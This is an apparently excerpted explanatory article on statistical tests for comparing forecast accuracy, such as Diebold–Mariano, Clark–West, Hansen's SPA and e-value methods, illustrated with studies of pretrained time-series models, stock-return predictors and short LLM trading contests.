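In Brini's comparison of volatility models, the pretrained model TTM had an average loss 1.6% lower than Log-HAR's for one-day forecasts. A gap that small could come from skill or from a few lucky days. The usual way to check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, which works with almost any loss function, including squared error, QLIKE and the log score.

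### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test compares two series of forecasts of the same outcomes:

1. For each date, subtract the model's loss from the benchmark's. A positive difference favours the model.
2. Average the differences over all the dates.
3. Estimate the standard error of that average, allowing for autocorrelation in the differences.
4. Divide the average by its standard error.

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the ratio is approximately standard normal in large samples. In a one-sided test of whether the model is better than the benchmark, a ratio above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.

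Here are ten days of made-up absolute errors for one-day forecasts, in percentage points:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| Model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Difference | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

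The differences have a variance of 0.042. If they are independent, the standard error of their average is √(0.042/10), or 0.065, and the ratio of the average to its standard error is 1.54. The model's average error is 11% lower and its error was smaller on six of the ten days, but the result is not statistically significant.

Ten days is also too few for the normal approximation. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that multiplies the ratio by

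√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) ÷ n]

where n is the number of forecasts and h the horizon. The tester then compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Here the ratio falls to 1.46 and the cut-off rises to 1.83.

### Overlapping forecasts and shared dates

If a model makes ten-day forecasts every day, one large price move affects ten losses in a row. To allow for this, the tester replaces the variance of the differences with

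γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(h − 1)]

where γ(k) is the covariance between differences k days apart.

Suppose the ten differences above came from two-day forecasts, in this order: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2. Then γ(1) is 0.033, and the formula gives 0.108 instead of 0.042. Before the small-sample correction, the ratio drops from 1.54 to 0.96. If a model's forecasts change slowly, 250 daily forecasts of ten-day returns contain about as much information as 25 non-overlapping ones.

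In the table's original order, γ(1) is −0.029 and the formula gives a variance of −0.016. A variance cannot be negative, so the test cannot be used. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this happens often when forecasts are made several steps ahead and samples are small. Estimators that give less weight to longer lags, such as Newey and West's, avoid the problem. Losses from volatility forecasts can stay correlated for much longer than the forecast horizon. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory* (Kruse, Leschinski and Will, 2016) extends the test to this case.

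Adding more assets helps less than their number suggests, because the same news moves many prices on the same day. If the loss differences of N assets have a correlation of ρ with each other, they provide as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent assets. At a correlation of 0.3, fifty shares provide about as much information as three independent ones. The safe procedure is to average the differences across assets on each date and apply the test to the daily averages.

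### When the larger model contains the benchmark

Many forecasting models contain their benchmark as a special case. For example, a regression of returns on the dividend yield becomes a constant forecast if the yield's coefficient is zero. If the yield is useless, the two models would be equally accurate if the modeller knew the true coefficient, but the modeller has to estimate it and will not get exactly zero. Each unnecessary coefficient estimated from R observations raises the expected squared error by about 1/R of the variance of returns. With 250 observations, one useless coefficient adds about 0.4% of that variance and ten add about 4%.

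The larger model should therefore do worse than the benchmark when its extra variables are useless, and the Diebold–Mariano ratio is centred below zero instead of at zero. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct this by adding back the squared gap between the two forecasts. With y for the outcome, f₁ for the benchmark and f₂ for the larger model, the adjusted difference on each date is

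(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² + (f₁ − f₂)²

The tester divides the average of this expression by its standard error, as before. If the benchmark forecasts a return of zero, the expression simplifies to 2 × y × f₂. Its average is then positive when a trader who held a position proportional to the forecast f₂ would have made money before costs.

Clark and West simulated 48 settings in which the extra variables were useless, using a test that should wrongly find them useful 10% of the time. The median rate was under 1% without the adjustment and about 8% with it. The unadjusted test was so strict that it would also miss many useful variables.

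A significant adjusted result means that the extra variables have some predictive value, but the larger model's forecasts may still be no better than the benchmark's. If a variable explains 0.3% of the variance of returns but estimating its coefficient adds error equal to 0.4% of that variance, the forecaster should stay with the benchmark.

A related problem arises when two models share some variables and each has others of its own. If none of the unshared variables matters, the forecasts become nearly identical in large samples, and the numerator and denominator of the test statistic are both close to zero. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) proposes adding a small random amount to each.

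### Models and forecasting methods

In the usual theory, which West formalised in 1996, researchers test whether two models would be equally accurate with the parameter values that unlimited data would give. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, ask instead which forecasts are better with the estimates a forecaster actually has. They compare forecasting methods, each of which includes the model, the way of estimating it and the amount of past data used. In their 2003 draft, they point out that a correct model with many parameters can forecast less accurately than a simpler, wrong one whose parameters are easier to estimate.

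Giacomini and White's test counts estimation error against the larger model, which is appropriate for someone choosing a forecast to use. Their theory requires each estimate to use only a limited span of past data, so the test works with a rolling window but not an expanding one. The Clark–West adjustment suits a researcher who wants to know whether a variable predicts returns at all.

A tester can also check whether anything known in advance indicates which method will do better. This involves multiplying each loss difference by quantities known when the forecasts were made, such as the past month's volatility, and testing whether the averages of these products are zero. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.1 lower than the benchmark's in calm months and 0.1 higher in turbulent ones, and calm and turbulent months are equally common. The ordinary test finds no difference, but a forecaster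 who looks at recent volatility could switch between the model and the benchmark and do better than either.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the hypothesis behind this test cannot hold when the parameters come from a rolling window. Under squared error, two different forecasts have the same expected loss on a given date only if the true expected return lies halfway between them. Rolling estimates move every day, so this cannot be true on every date. Rejecting exact equality is therefore less informative than it looks, and the tester should also check that switching models would have improved the forecasts on later data.

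### Several rivals at once

If a tester compares 60 independent models with a benchmark, each at the 5% level, and none is truly better, there is a 95% chance that at least one will look significantly better. To reduce that chance to 5%, the tester would have to raise the cut-off for the test statistic from 1.645 to about 3.1. Real models make similar errors, so the right cut-off is usually lower than 3.1, by an amount that depends on how closely their losses are related.

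Hansen's test for superior predictive ability (SPA), published in 2005, estimates its cut-off from the data. Its null hypothesis is that no model beats the benchmark. The test statistic is the largest of the models' Diebold–Mariano ratios, or zero if they are all negative. The tester creates many artificial samples by drawing blocks of dates at random, keeping all models' losses from a date together. The tester also shifts the loss differences so that no model has a true advantage. The p-value is the share of these samples whose test statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data.

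Hansen's SPA test refines White's "reality check" of 2000, which Bao and colleagues used to compare 80 density models with a single benchmark. The reality check treats every rival as if it were as good as the benchmark, so adding poor models makes it harder to show that a good one beats the benchmark. SPA gives little weight to models that are clearly worse, and it divides each model's advantage by its standard error.

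When there is no natural benchmark, the tester can use the model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason published in 2011. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. Each time the test rejects this, the tester removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest. The remaining models include the best one with a stated probability, such as 95%. With noisy data, most of the models may remain, including the no-change forecast, in which case the tester cannot tell which is best. The remaining models may also all be bad, because the procedure compares them only with each other.

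### Pretrained models on index futures

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) used SPA in a study designed to limit the search for lucky results. It tested five pretrained time-series models (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex) on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to trade at a later date. It separately tested Kronos, which its makers trained on more than 12 billion records of market prices and volumes.

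Each of the five models forecast returns over the next 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The models received recent data in four forms: prices, log returns, returns divided by recent volatility, and a "volume clock", which starts a new observation after a fixed number of contracts have traded instead of every minute. Five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets make 160 combinations, or cells.

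Upadhyay froze a first plan on 2 November 2026 and locked the main hypotheses and the code early on 4 November. The main test data, from January 2025 to spring 2026, stayed closed until about five hours later. To count as a success, a cell needed an average absolute error at least 0.5% below that of the no-change forecast, with a 95% interval entirely below equality. None of the 160 cells succeeded:

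| Input | Error ÷ error of no-change |
|---|---|
| Prices | 1.019 to 1.145 |
| Log returns and volatility-scaled returns | 1.007 to 2.07 |
| Volume clock | 1.07 to 139 |

Every cell's interval lay above 1, so each model was measurably worse than a forecast of no change. The extreme errors with the volume clock came from running models hundreds of steps ahead, far beyond what their makers designed them for, so they are not evidence against volume clocks in general. A later check without the volume clock, on 39 days from September and October 2026, found no successes in 120 cells.

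The SPA test covered the 60 cells per market that used transformed inputs, and its p-value was 1.000 in both markets. Every cell did worse than the benchmark, so the test statistic is zero. No artificial sample can have a lower statistic, so the p-value must be 1.000 and is not overwhelming evidence against skill. The intervals in the individual cells are more informative.

The forecasts seem to have failed mainly because they were too large. When Upadhyay gave the models real price moves with randomly assigned signs, they forecast moves of about the same size as on the real data. Rescaling the forecasts with hindsight, on earlier data, lowered the best error ratio only to 0.9965, still above the 0.995 required.

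On the earlier data, Kronos's 30-minute Nasdaq forecasts had 1.72 times the error of a no-change forecast. Training the same kind of model from scratch on Nasdaq data reduced the ratio to 1.10, while fine-tuning the pretrained version raised it to 1.99.

The daily forecasts for the Nasdaq looked better at first. Over 349 days, they had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the next day's return, with a p-value of 0.015. But trading one small contract in the direction of the forecast earned $4,682, compared with $13,587 for always holding one. Over 119 later days, the correlation was −0.008. The S&P 500 forecasts passed both the correlation and trading checks on later data, but Upadhyay did not count this as a discovery because it was one of four results examined after the main test had failed.

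### Three measures that suggested skill

The models in the same study looked good on several popular measures. The correlation between forecast and actual price levels was at least 0.9996 for every model and horizon. The no-change forecast scored even higher, as it did in the S&P 500 study described earlier.

A second measure is the correlation between the ranking of a day's forecasts and the ranking of the returns that followed, averaged over all days. A rule that always expects the price to return to its average over the past 400 minutes scored 0.348 at 30 minutes and 0.604 at 120 minutes. Kronos scored 0.188 at 30 minutes, which would be impressive without that comparison. When all days are ranked together, the correlation at 30 minutes is about −0.03 for both Kronos and the rule.

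The daily measure rewards this rule even on a random walk. Suppose someone makes two forecasts a day, and each forecast is lower the higher the current price. If the price rises between them, the first forecast turns out to be the higher of the two, and a rise followed it. If the price falls, the first is the lower and a fall followed it. Either way, the first forecast tends to rank correctly, but only because the move it was supposed to predict also changed the second forecast. For n forecasts a day, one step apart, Upadhyay proves that the expected covariance is

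σ²(n − 1) ÷ (2n)

where σ² is the variance of each step. This is positive although no forecast has any skill. Giving every one-minute Nasdaq return a random sign destroyed any predictable direction, but the return-to-average rule still scored 0.331 on average at 30 minutes, or 95% of its real score. A tester can avoid the problem by ranking all days together, or by ranking many assets at one moment, and by running the same measure on data with random signs.

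The third apparent success concerned volatility. With volatility-scaled returns as input, Moirai beat HAR at five minutes on the main test data in both markets and passed the rule that the plan had set. But the scaling already uses an exponentially weighted moving average of past squared returns, and this average did better than Moirai when used as the forecast:

| Ratio of QLIKE losses | Nasdaq-100 | S&P 500 |
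|---|---|---|
| Moirai ÷ HAR | 0.971 | 0.981 |
| Moving average ÷ HAR | 0.955 | 0.968 |
| Moirai ÷ moving average | 1.016 | 1.014 |

Moirai was significantly worse than the moving average in both markets, and no model beat HAR in the later check. Without a separate comparison against the moving average, the result would have looked like a gain from pretraining.

### What the futures study could not rule out

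To find out how strong a signal must be for the tests to detect it, Upadhyay kept the real sizes of the one-minute returns but made each return repeat the previous one's direction with a chosen probability. The table gives the number of detections in 11 simulated series. The "oracle" forecasts use the rule itself, while the ridge regression is fitted to data produced by the same rule.

| Market and horizon | Chance of repeating | Oracle | Ridge | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
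|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P 500, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Below about 60%, even the oracle rarely passed. Any real pattern in such heavily traded contracts is likely to be weaker than that, so the study's results do not rule out useful information in the forecasts. The low counts for the pretrained models also understate what they learned. At five minutes and 80%, their reduction in error was between a third and half of the oracle's, but they often failed one of the three conditions for a detection.

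The study cannot rule out profitable trading either. For a trader who follows the sign of every forecast, the upper end of the 95% interval for profit exceeded trading costs in 60% of the Nasdaq cells and 29% of the S&P 500 cells. The firm result is only that the forecasts, as the models issued them, were less accurate than a forecast of no change.

The locked plan is weaker protection than it sounds. Upadhyay recorded it on local computers instead of with an outside registry, did not keep the earlier versions, and printed the average and standard deviation of the test returns before freezing it. The later 39 days had already passed when the plan was written. Another AI program, not a person, carried out the independent check of the code. These weaknesses would matter more if the study had reported a success, because they left its author more room to search for one. The two markets also move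 closely together, so the second adds little independent evidence.

### Pretrained models on shares

Studies of individual shares report more favourable results. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) compared six pretrained models with five that they trained separately on each share. The models forecast the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan and Meta for the next 20 trading days, in ten test windows between August 2024 and February 2026. A pretrained model had the lowest error in eight of ten tasks, counting each share's percentage and log returns as separate tasks.

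Most of these wins were over weak competitors. TimesFM ranked first for Apple and JPMorgan even though its errors were 3% to 5% higher than those of the no-change forecast. Two of the ten reported Diebold–Mariano tests were significant, for Chronos on Amazon and Moirai on Alphabet. Both had p-values of 0.0421, without adjusting for the number of models and tasks.

The second gain is hard to believe. Moirai's error for Alphabet was 23% lower than the no-change forecast's. If returns are normally distributed, a reduction this large would require the forecasts to explain about 40% of the variance of daily returns, but the paper gives 1% as a typical upper limit.

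The tables also suggest that the models did not all face the same data. Readers can calculate the no-change forecast's error from a model's error and its improvement over no-change, and the result should be the same for every model tested on the same returns. For Apple's log returns, it is 1.01% using the TimesFM row and 1.21% using the Chronos row. This makes the rankings unreliable, since TimesFM has a lower error than Chronos but did worse than the no-change forecast, while Chronos did slightly better than no-change.

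*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) uses a much larger sample, with 34 years of daily returns from 94 countries and regions. The strongest conventional model in the comparison was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. On American shares, its out-of-sample R-squared was between −0.25% and −0.03%, depending on how many past days it used. The large version of Chronos, used without further training, scored between −46.86% and −1.37%.

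A model can misjudge the size of returns and still rank shares usefully, so Rahimikia and colleagues simulated buying the shares with the highest forecasts and betting against those with the lowest. With 512 past days as input, CatBoost had a Sharpe ratio of 6.39 before trading costs, and Chronos had 2.92. Fine-tuning Chronos on financial data reduced its best result to 0.07, but a smaller version trained on financial data from the start reached 5.42. A version of TimesFM trained on worldwide returns and company characteristics reached 7.62, above CatBoost.

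These portfolios trade every day and give small companies the same weight as large ones, so trading costs greatly affect their returns. Some models still had positive Sharpe ratios with costs of 0.2%, but every model in the cost comparison had a negative ratio at 0.4%. There is fairly strong evidence that training on financial data improves rankings, but much weaker evidence that investors could profit from them.

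### Predictors of the whole stock market

Welch and Goyal's 2008 study tested how well dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and other variables predict the US stock market's return above that of safe assets, using data that in some cases go back to the nineteenth century. Their benchmark was the average past return, recalculated at each forecast date. Most of the regressions had predicted poorly for 30 years, both in-sample and out-of-sample. The earlier evidence for many of them depended heavily on the oil shock of 1973 to 1975.

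Campbell and Thompson replied the same year that the regressions had failed partly because they produced forecasts no sensible investor would use. They set a coefficient to zero when its sign contradicted economic theory, and when a regression predicted that shares would do worse than safe assets, they forecast equal returns instead. With these restrictions, many of the predictors beat the historical average. The gains were small, with monthly out-of-sample R-squared values typically below 1%.

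They also showed why a small R-squared can be valuable. For an investor who trades off average return against variance, the predictor raises the average return above the safe rate by a proportion of roughly

R² ÷ S²

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the market over the same period as the forecast. With an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the monthly S² is 1.3%, so a monthly R-squared of 0.5% would raise the investor's average excess return by almost 40%, partly because the investor takes more risk when the forecast is high. This calculation assumes that the relationship continues and that trading is free.

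The restrictions are reasonable, but Campbell and Thompson proposed them after seeing how the unrestricted regressions had failed. Later data provide a cleaner test. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov extended the work to the end of 2021, testing 29 variables from 26 newer papers and 17 older variables. Most had lost their empirical support, although a handful still performed reasonably well. The samples included the years in which researchers had first found each variable, which should have improved the results.

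### Does splitting the sample waste data?

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) objects to researchers splitting a sample to compare models with the Diebold-Mariano test. He and Mariano designed the test to compare forecasts, such as those in a published survey, rather than models. A researcher who has the models can usually compare them more simply and convincingly on the full sample.

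An example shows how much splitting can cost. Suppose a variable truly explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns, and a researcher has 600 months of data. The researcher can test the variable's coefficient on the full sample, or estimate it from the first 300 months and compare forecasts over the last 300. If returns are normal and the average return is known, these are the chances of a significant result at the 5% level:

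| Test | Months used to judge | Chance of detecting the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficient | 600 | 54% |
| Clark–West | 300 | 30% |
| Diebold–Mariano | 300 | 13% |

Weak out-of-sample results are therefore poor evidence that a variable is useless. Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, make a similar argument about the many predictors that pass in-sample tests but fail out-of-sample ones. Data mining, which means trying many models and reporting the best, can affect both kinds of test, although researchers often blame it for these failures. A researcher who sees a disappointing out-of-sample result can change the model and run the test again, as Inoue and Kilian's 2002 draft points out. With cut-offs that account for the search, both kinds of test are reliable, and in many practical cases the in-sample test has more power.

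Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, reply that out-of-sample tests are less likely than in-sample tests to produce a false positive when researchers try many models and use the standard cut-offs. A useless model with k coefficients improves the in-sample fit by k units of error variance on average, but worsens the out-of-sample fit by the same amount. They simulated a researcher who tries every regression with four predictors from a pool of useless ones. A single regression has a 5% chance of beating the benchmark in-sample by the margin needed for significance, but the researcher has to try all 4,845 combinations of four predictors from a pool of 20 to have the same chance out-of-sample.

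The protection against data mining comes from the penalty that estimation error imposes on large models. The Clark–West adjustment removes that penalty, so it also weakens the protection. Researchers can also data-mine by choosing where to split the sample. Hansen and Timmermann report that searching for a favourable split can raise a 5% false positive rate to more than 20%.

Much of the disagreement about splitting the sample comes from people asking different questions. An in-sample test suits a researcher who wants to know whether dividend yields have any relationship with later returns. An investor needs to know whether someone with only past data could have estimated that relationship well enough to use it. Splitting the sample imitates that problem directly. *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (2009) offers a compromise, using the full sample to test whether a variable's effect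 can be estimated precisely enough to improve forecasts.

Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results. If a model forecasts well out of sample but fits poorly in sample, its success is more likely to be luck.

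## How much a few days of agreement can show

People who promote a model often offer far less data than these tests need, such as a week of correct forecasts or two weeks in which losses stayed within the stated limit. A tester can weigh such a record by calculating the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under a good model divided by its probability under a poor one.

The tester multiplies the prior odds that the model is good by the likelihood ratio to get the updated odds. Suppose the tester starts with a 10% chance that the model is good, or odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 20 raises that chance to 69%, but a ratio of 1.2 raises it to only 12%. Even a record that fits a good model perfectly is very weak evidence for it if the record fits a poor model nearly as well.

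If days are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add up. We can therefore compare different kinds of claim by the number of days it takes for the expected sum of the logarithms to reach 3, assuming the better model is true. After that many days, a tester who started at even odds would typically be at about 20 to 1 in favor of that model, because e³ is about 20.

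### Direction

Suppose a model gets the direction of a share right on at least four days out of five. A coin does this with a probability of 6/32, or 19%. A model with a true hit rate of 53% does it with a probability of

5 × 0.53⁴ × 0.47 + 0.53⁵ = 23%

The likelihood ratio is 1.21. Even a perfect week would give only 1.34, because each hit multiplies the ratio by 0.53/0.50 = 1.06.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 53% hit rate in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs

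[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 2,180 days

That is almost nine years of trading, assuming the calls are independent and the hit rate never changes. A hit rate of 55% would take about 780 days. Upadhyay's futures tests had a similar limit and rarely detected a planted pattern that held less than 60% of the time.

Asking for probabilities doesn't shorten the wait for enough evidence. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a live benchmark in which AI agents forecast yes-or-no events from the prediction market Polymarket. They calculate that an agent needs about 350 forecasts to show a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's, and about 1,400 to show an advantage of 0.01. Correctly stating a 53% chance of a rise beats a constant 50% by only 0.0009, which would take about 6,800 forecasts to show by their formula. That number is higher than 2,180 because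 the agent has to show that its forecasts score better than a constant 50%, and a constant 53% does so only if the true rate is above 51.5%.

### A risk limit that held

If a 1% VaR limit is correct, the chance of five days without an exceedance is 0.99⁵, or 95%. If losses exceed the limit on 5% of days, the chance is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Five days without an exceedance are therefore only 1.23 times as likely under the correct limit, and it would take 73 in a row for that ratio to reach 20.

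Exceedances are much stronger evidence. Each one is five times as probable under the poor model, and exactly two in five days are 22 times as probable. Two exceedances in a week can therefore discredit the limit, although a week without any barely supports it. These figures assume that days are independent and that the limit is badly wrong. When the exceedance rate is only doubled, Kupiec's test usually misses the error even after 250 days, as shown earlier.

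### Drift

Take two models that agree on a volatility of 20% a year but differ by 10 percentage points in annual drift. For a share at 100, their forecasts for next week differ by 0.2, while the price typically moves by 2.8. If log returns are normal and the volatility is correct, the expected log-likelihood gain of the true model after T years is

(0.10)² × T ÷ (2 × 0.20²) = 0.125T

The average gain reaches 3 after 24 years. The evidence favours the wrong model 49% of the time after a single week, and still does so 11% of the time after 24 years because the actual gain varies around the average.

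The t-statistic of a trading strategy's average return is roughly its annualized Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Gencay (2026) concludes in *What survives honest evaluation?* that confirming moderate advantages in slow-trading strategies takes decades of new data or many separate bets.

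### Volatility

Suppose returns are independent and normal with a mean of zero and a true volatility of σ, and a model states s instead. The expected gain of the true model over this one is, per day,

ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − ½

If daily returns are normally distributed with mean zero, the log likelihood of a model that overstates volatility by half falls behind that of the true model by an average of 0.128 a day. The expected gap reaches 3, a likelihood ratio of about 20, in about 24 days. If the model overstates volatility by a fifth, this takes about 100 days. Understatement shows up sooner because it makes large moves look nearly impossible, so for a model that states half the true volatility, the gap reaches 3 in about four days.

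| Claim | Poorer model | Expected log gain in five days | Trading days to reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction right 53% of the time | Right 50% of the time | 0.009 | 1,670 |
| Loss limit exceeded on 1% of days | Exceeded on 5% | 0.12 | 121 |
| Drift | Wrong by 10 points a year | 0.0025 | 6,050 |
| Volatility | Half too high | 0.64 | 24 |
| Volatility | A fifth too high | 0.15 | 102 |

A short test can thus expose a gross error in volatility, but it cannot confirm a claim about drift or direction.

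A few days of returns cannot measure volatility precisely. With five daily returns, the sum of the squared returns divided by the true variance σ² follows a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom. This ratio has a 95% probability of falling between 0.83 and 12.83, so the true volatility lies between √(5/12.83) = 0.62 and √(5/0.83) = 2.45 times the estimate. After 20 days the range is 0.77 to 1.44, and after 250 it is 0.92 to 1.10. If returns have fat tails, with a kurtosis of 6, the variance estimate needs two and a half times as many days for the same precision.

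### Twenty shares in the same week

Testing more shares does not fully make up for having only a week of data, because shares tend to move together. Suppose a model predicts that twenty shares will all rise, and fifteen or more do. If each share had an even chance of rising, the probability of this would be 2% if the shares moved independently, but about 21% if their returns were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. The twenty predictions are therefore closer to a single bet on the market than to twenty separate tests. A model that predicts rises for half the shares and falls for the other half is less exposed to this, though shares in one industry still move together.

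Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, met the same problem in about six months of records from language-model agents that traded cryptocurrencies and similar contracts. Treating each position as independent made their confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. They now use the market day rather than the trade as the unit of evidence.

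Correcting for dependence between trades can change a conclusion. Over one four-day window, the agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades, while a sample of human traders made money on 50% of about 16,000. If every trade were independent, the gap would be 3.4 standard errors. With standard errors 2.5 times as large, the gap is 1.4 standard errors.

### Prices every five minutes

More frequent prices are another way to get more data from a week. As explained earlier, they help with volatility but not with drift.

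In the likelihood calculation, splitting each day into m intervals divides both the difference in drift and the variance by m. Each interval provides 1/m of the day's expected gain, so the total stays the same.

For volatility, the gain from each return depends only on the ratio of s to σ, so m returns a day give m times as much evidence as one. With five-minute returns, the evidence against a model that overstates volatility by half would reach the yardstick in about two hours. Five days contain 390 such returns, which narrow the range for the true volatility to between 0.93 and 1.08 times the estimate. This calculation assumes constant volatility, ignores the bounce between buying and selling prices, and applies only to the week measured.

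### Calm weeks and crises

On a day when two models make the same forecast, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Suppose one model always forecasts a daily volatility of 0.8%, while another forecasts 0.8% in calm periods and 2% in turbulent ones. They can't be distinguished using calm days, however many there are. If turbulence comes and the true volatility is 2%, the log likelihood ratio is expected to move 1.7 a day in the second model's favor, so two days are enough to show that the constant model is wrong, though its user may have lost a great deal of money by then.

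Wang notes that a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost a third of its value in 23 trading days in 2020. With constant daily volatility of 0.8% and no drift, the standard deviation over that period would be 3.8%, so the fall was almost nine times as large. If such a crisis begins once a decade on average, a 50-day test has about a 2% chance of including the start of one.

### Stopping while the results look good

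These calculations also assume that nobody chose the test period after seeing the results. Someone who made five calls a week by flipping a coin would have an 87% chance of getting four or more right in at least one of ten weeks. If a seller shows only that week, it is very little evidence of skill.

Stopping early works in much the same way. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its benchmark, and the tester applies an ordinary 5% test after every day, stopping at the first significant result. If the daily differences are normal with a known variance, these are the chances of a false result:

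| Daily checks | Chance of a "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

Half of these false results favour the model. A tester who never gave up would be certain to get one eventually.

Barton and colleagues noticed they were doing something similar. They kept rechecking one p-value as data came in, and it went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Depending on when they stopped, they could have reported a strong effect, no effect or a moderate one.

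### Tests that allow daily checks

The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it is an e-value. If each call is decided by a coin flip, the expected multiplier in the direction example is 0.5 × 1.06 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 1. So, as with the VaR backtests described earlier, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks it.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses likelihood ratios in this way to test calibration. According to the paper, simply multiplying the daily values does not work for forecasts more than one period ahead. Testing ten-day forecasts therefore requires a modified method or forecasts that do not overlap.

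*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives a way to compare two forecasters without assuming any particular distribution. It uses the difference between their scores on each outcome, for bounded scores such as the Brier score. From these differences it calculates a confidence sequence, a range for the average expected difference so far that is updated after every outcome. With 95% probability, the range contains the true value at every date. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is this reliable only for one date fixed in advance.

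Choe and Ramdas compared the probabilities that the website FiveThirtyEight gave for 25,165 baseball games with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. The range showed that the Las Vegas forecasts were better on average from about the 10,000th game. Their method tests whether one forecaster is better on average. An earlier sequential test, by Henzi and Ziegel, has a stricter null hypothesis, that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Rejecting it shows only that the other forecaster was better on at least one occasion, which is seldom surprising.

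A standard confidence sequence lets the tester stop at any time, but for normal data with a known variance it is about 55% wider than an ordinary interval, even at the sample size for which the tester tunes it. Matching the ordinary interval's width takes about 2.4 times as much data. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to more than two forecasters, including with the CRPS and the quantile loss.

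Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, simulated how long such tests take to catch a risk model that understates both the VaR and the expected shortfall. These are the days needed for an 80% chance of detection, at the 95% risk level and with a threshold of 20:

| Stated risk as a share of true risk | Normal losses | Fat-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 90 |
| 70% | 163 | 318 |
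| 90% | 1,610 | 4,118 |

Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend a threshold of 3.5 in practice, which cuts the 59 days to 33 and the 1,610 days to 974. In their simulations with normal losses, this threshold rejected 3.7% of correct forecasts within 1,000 days, but it lacks the guarantee for unlimited monitoring.

A simple e-value for variance forecasts is the squared deviation from the mean divided by the forecast variance. Whatever the shape of the distribution, its expected value exceeds 1 only if the forecast is too low. A tester who stakes 10% on it each day multiplies the evidence by 0.9 plus a tenth of that ratio. A move of four forecast standard deviations from the mean then multiplies the evidence by 2.5.

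### LiveTradeBench's fifty days

Live trading contests between language models usually last only a few weeks, so they are a good test of these ideas. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran 21 models from 18 August to 24 October 2025, which they count as 50 trading days. Each model received live prices and news and divided a simulated portfolio between cash and shares in 15 large American companies. In a separate contest, the models bet on ten Polymarket questions.

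All 21 made money on the shares, with returns of 1.8% to 6.3%. Yu and colleagues report annualised Sharpe ratios without standard errors. For independent daily returns, the standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. Fifty days give 49 returns and a standard error of about 2.3, which leads to these intervals:

| Model | Return on shares | Sharpe ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
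|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (best) | 6.25% | 2.64 | −1.8 to 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | 5.31% | 2.19 | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.73% | 1.51 | −2.9 to 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (worst) | 1.78% | 0.60 | −3.8 to 5.0 |

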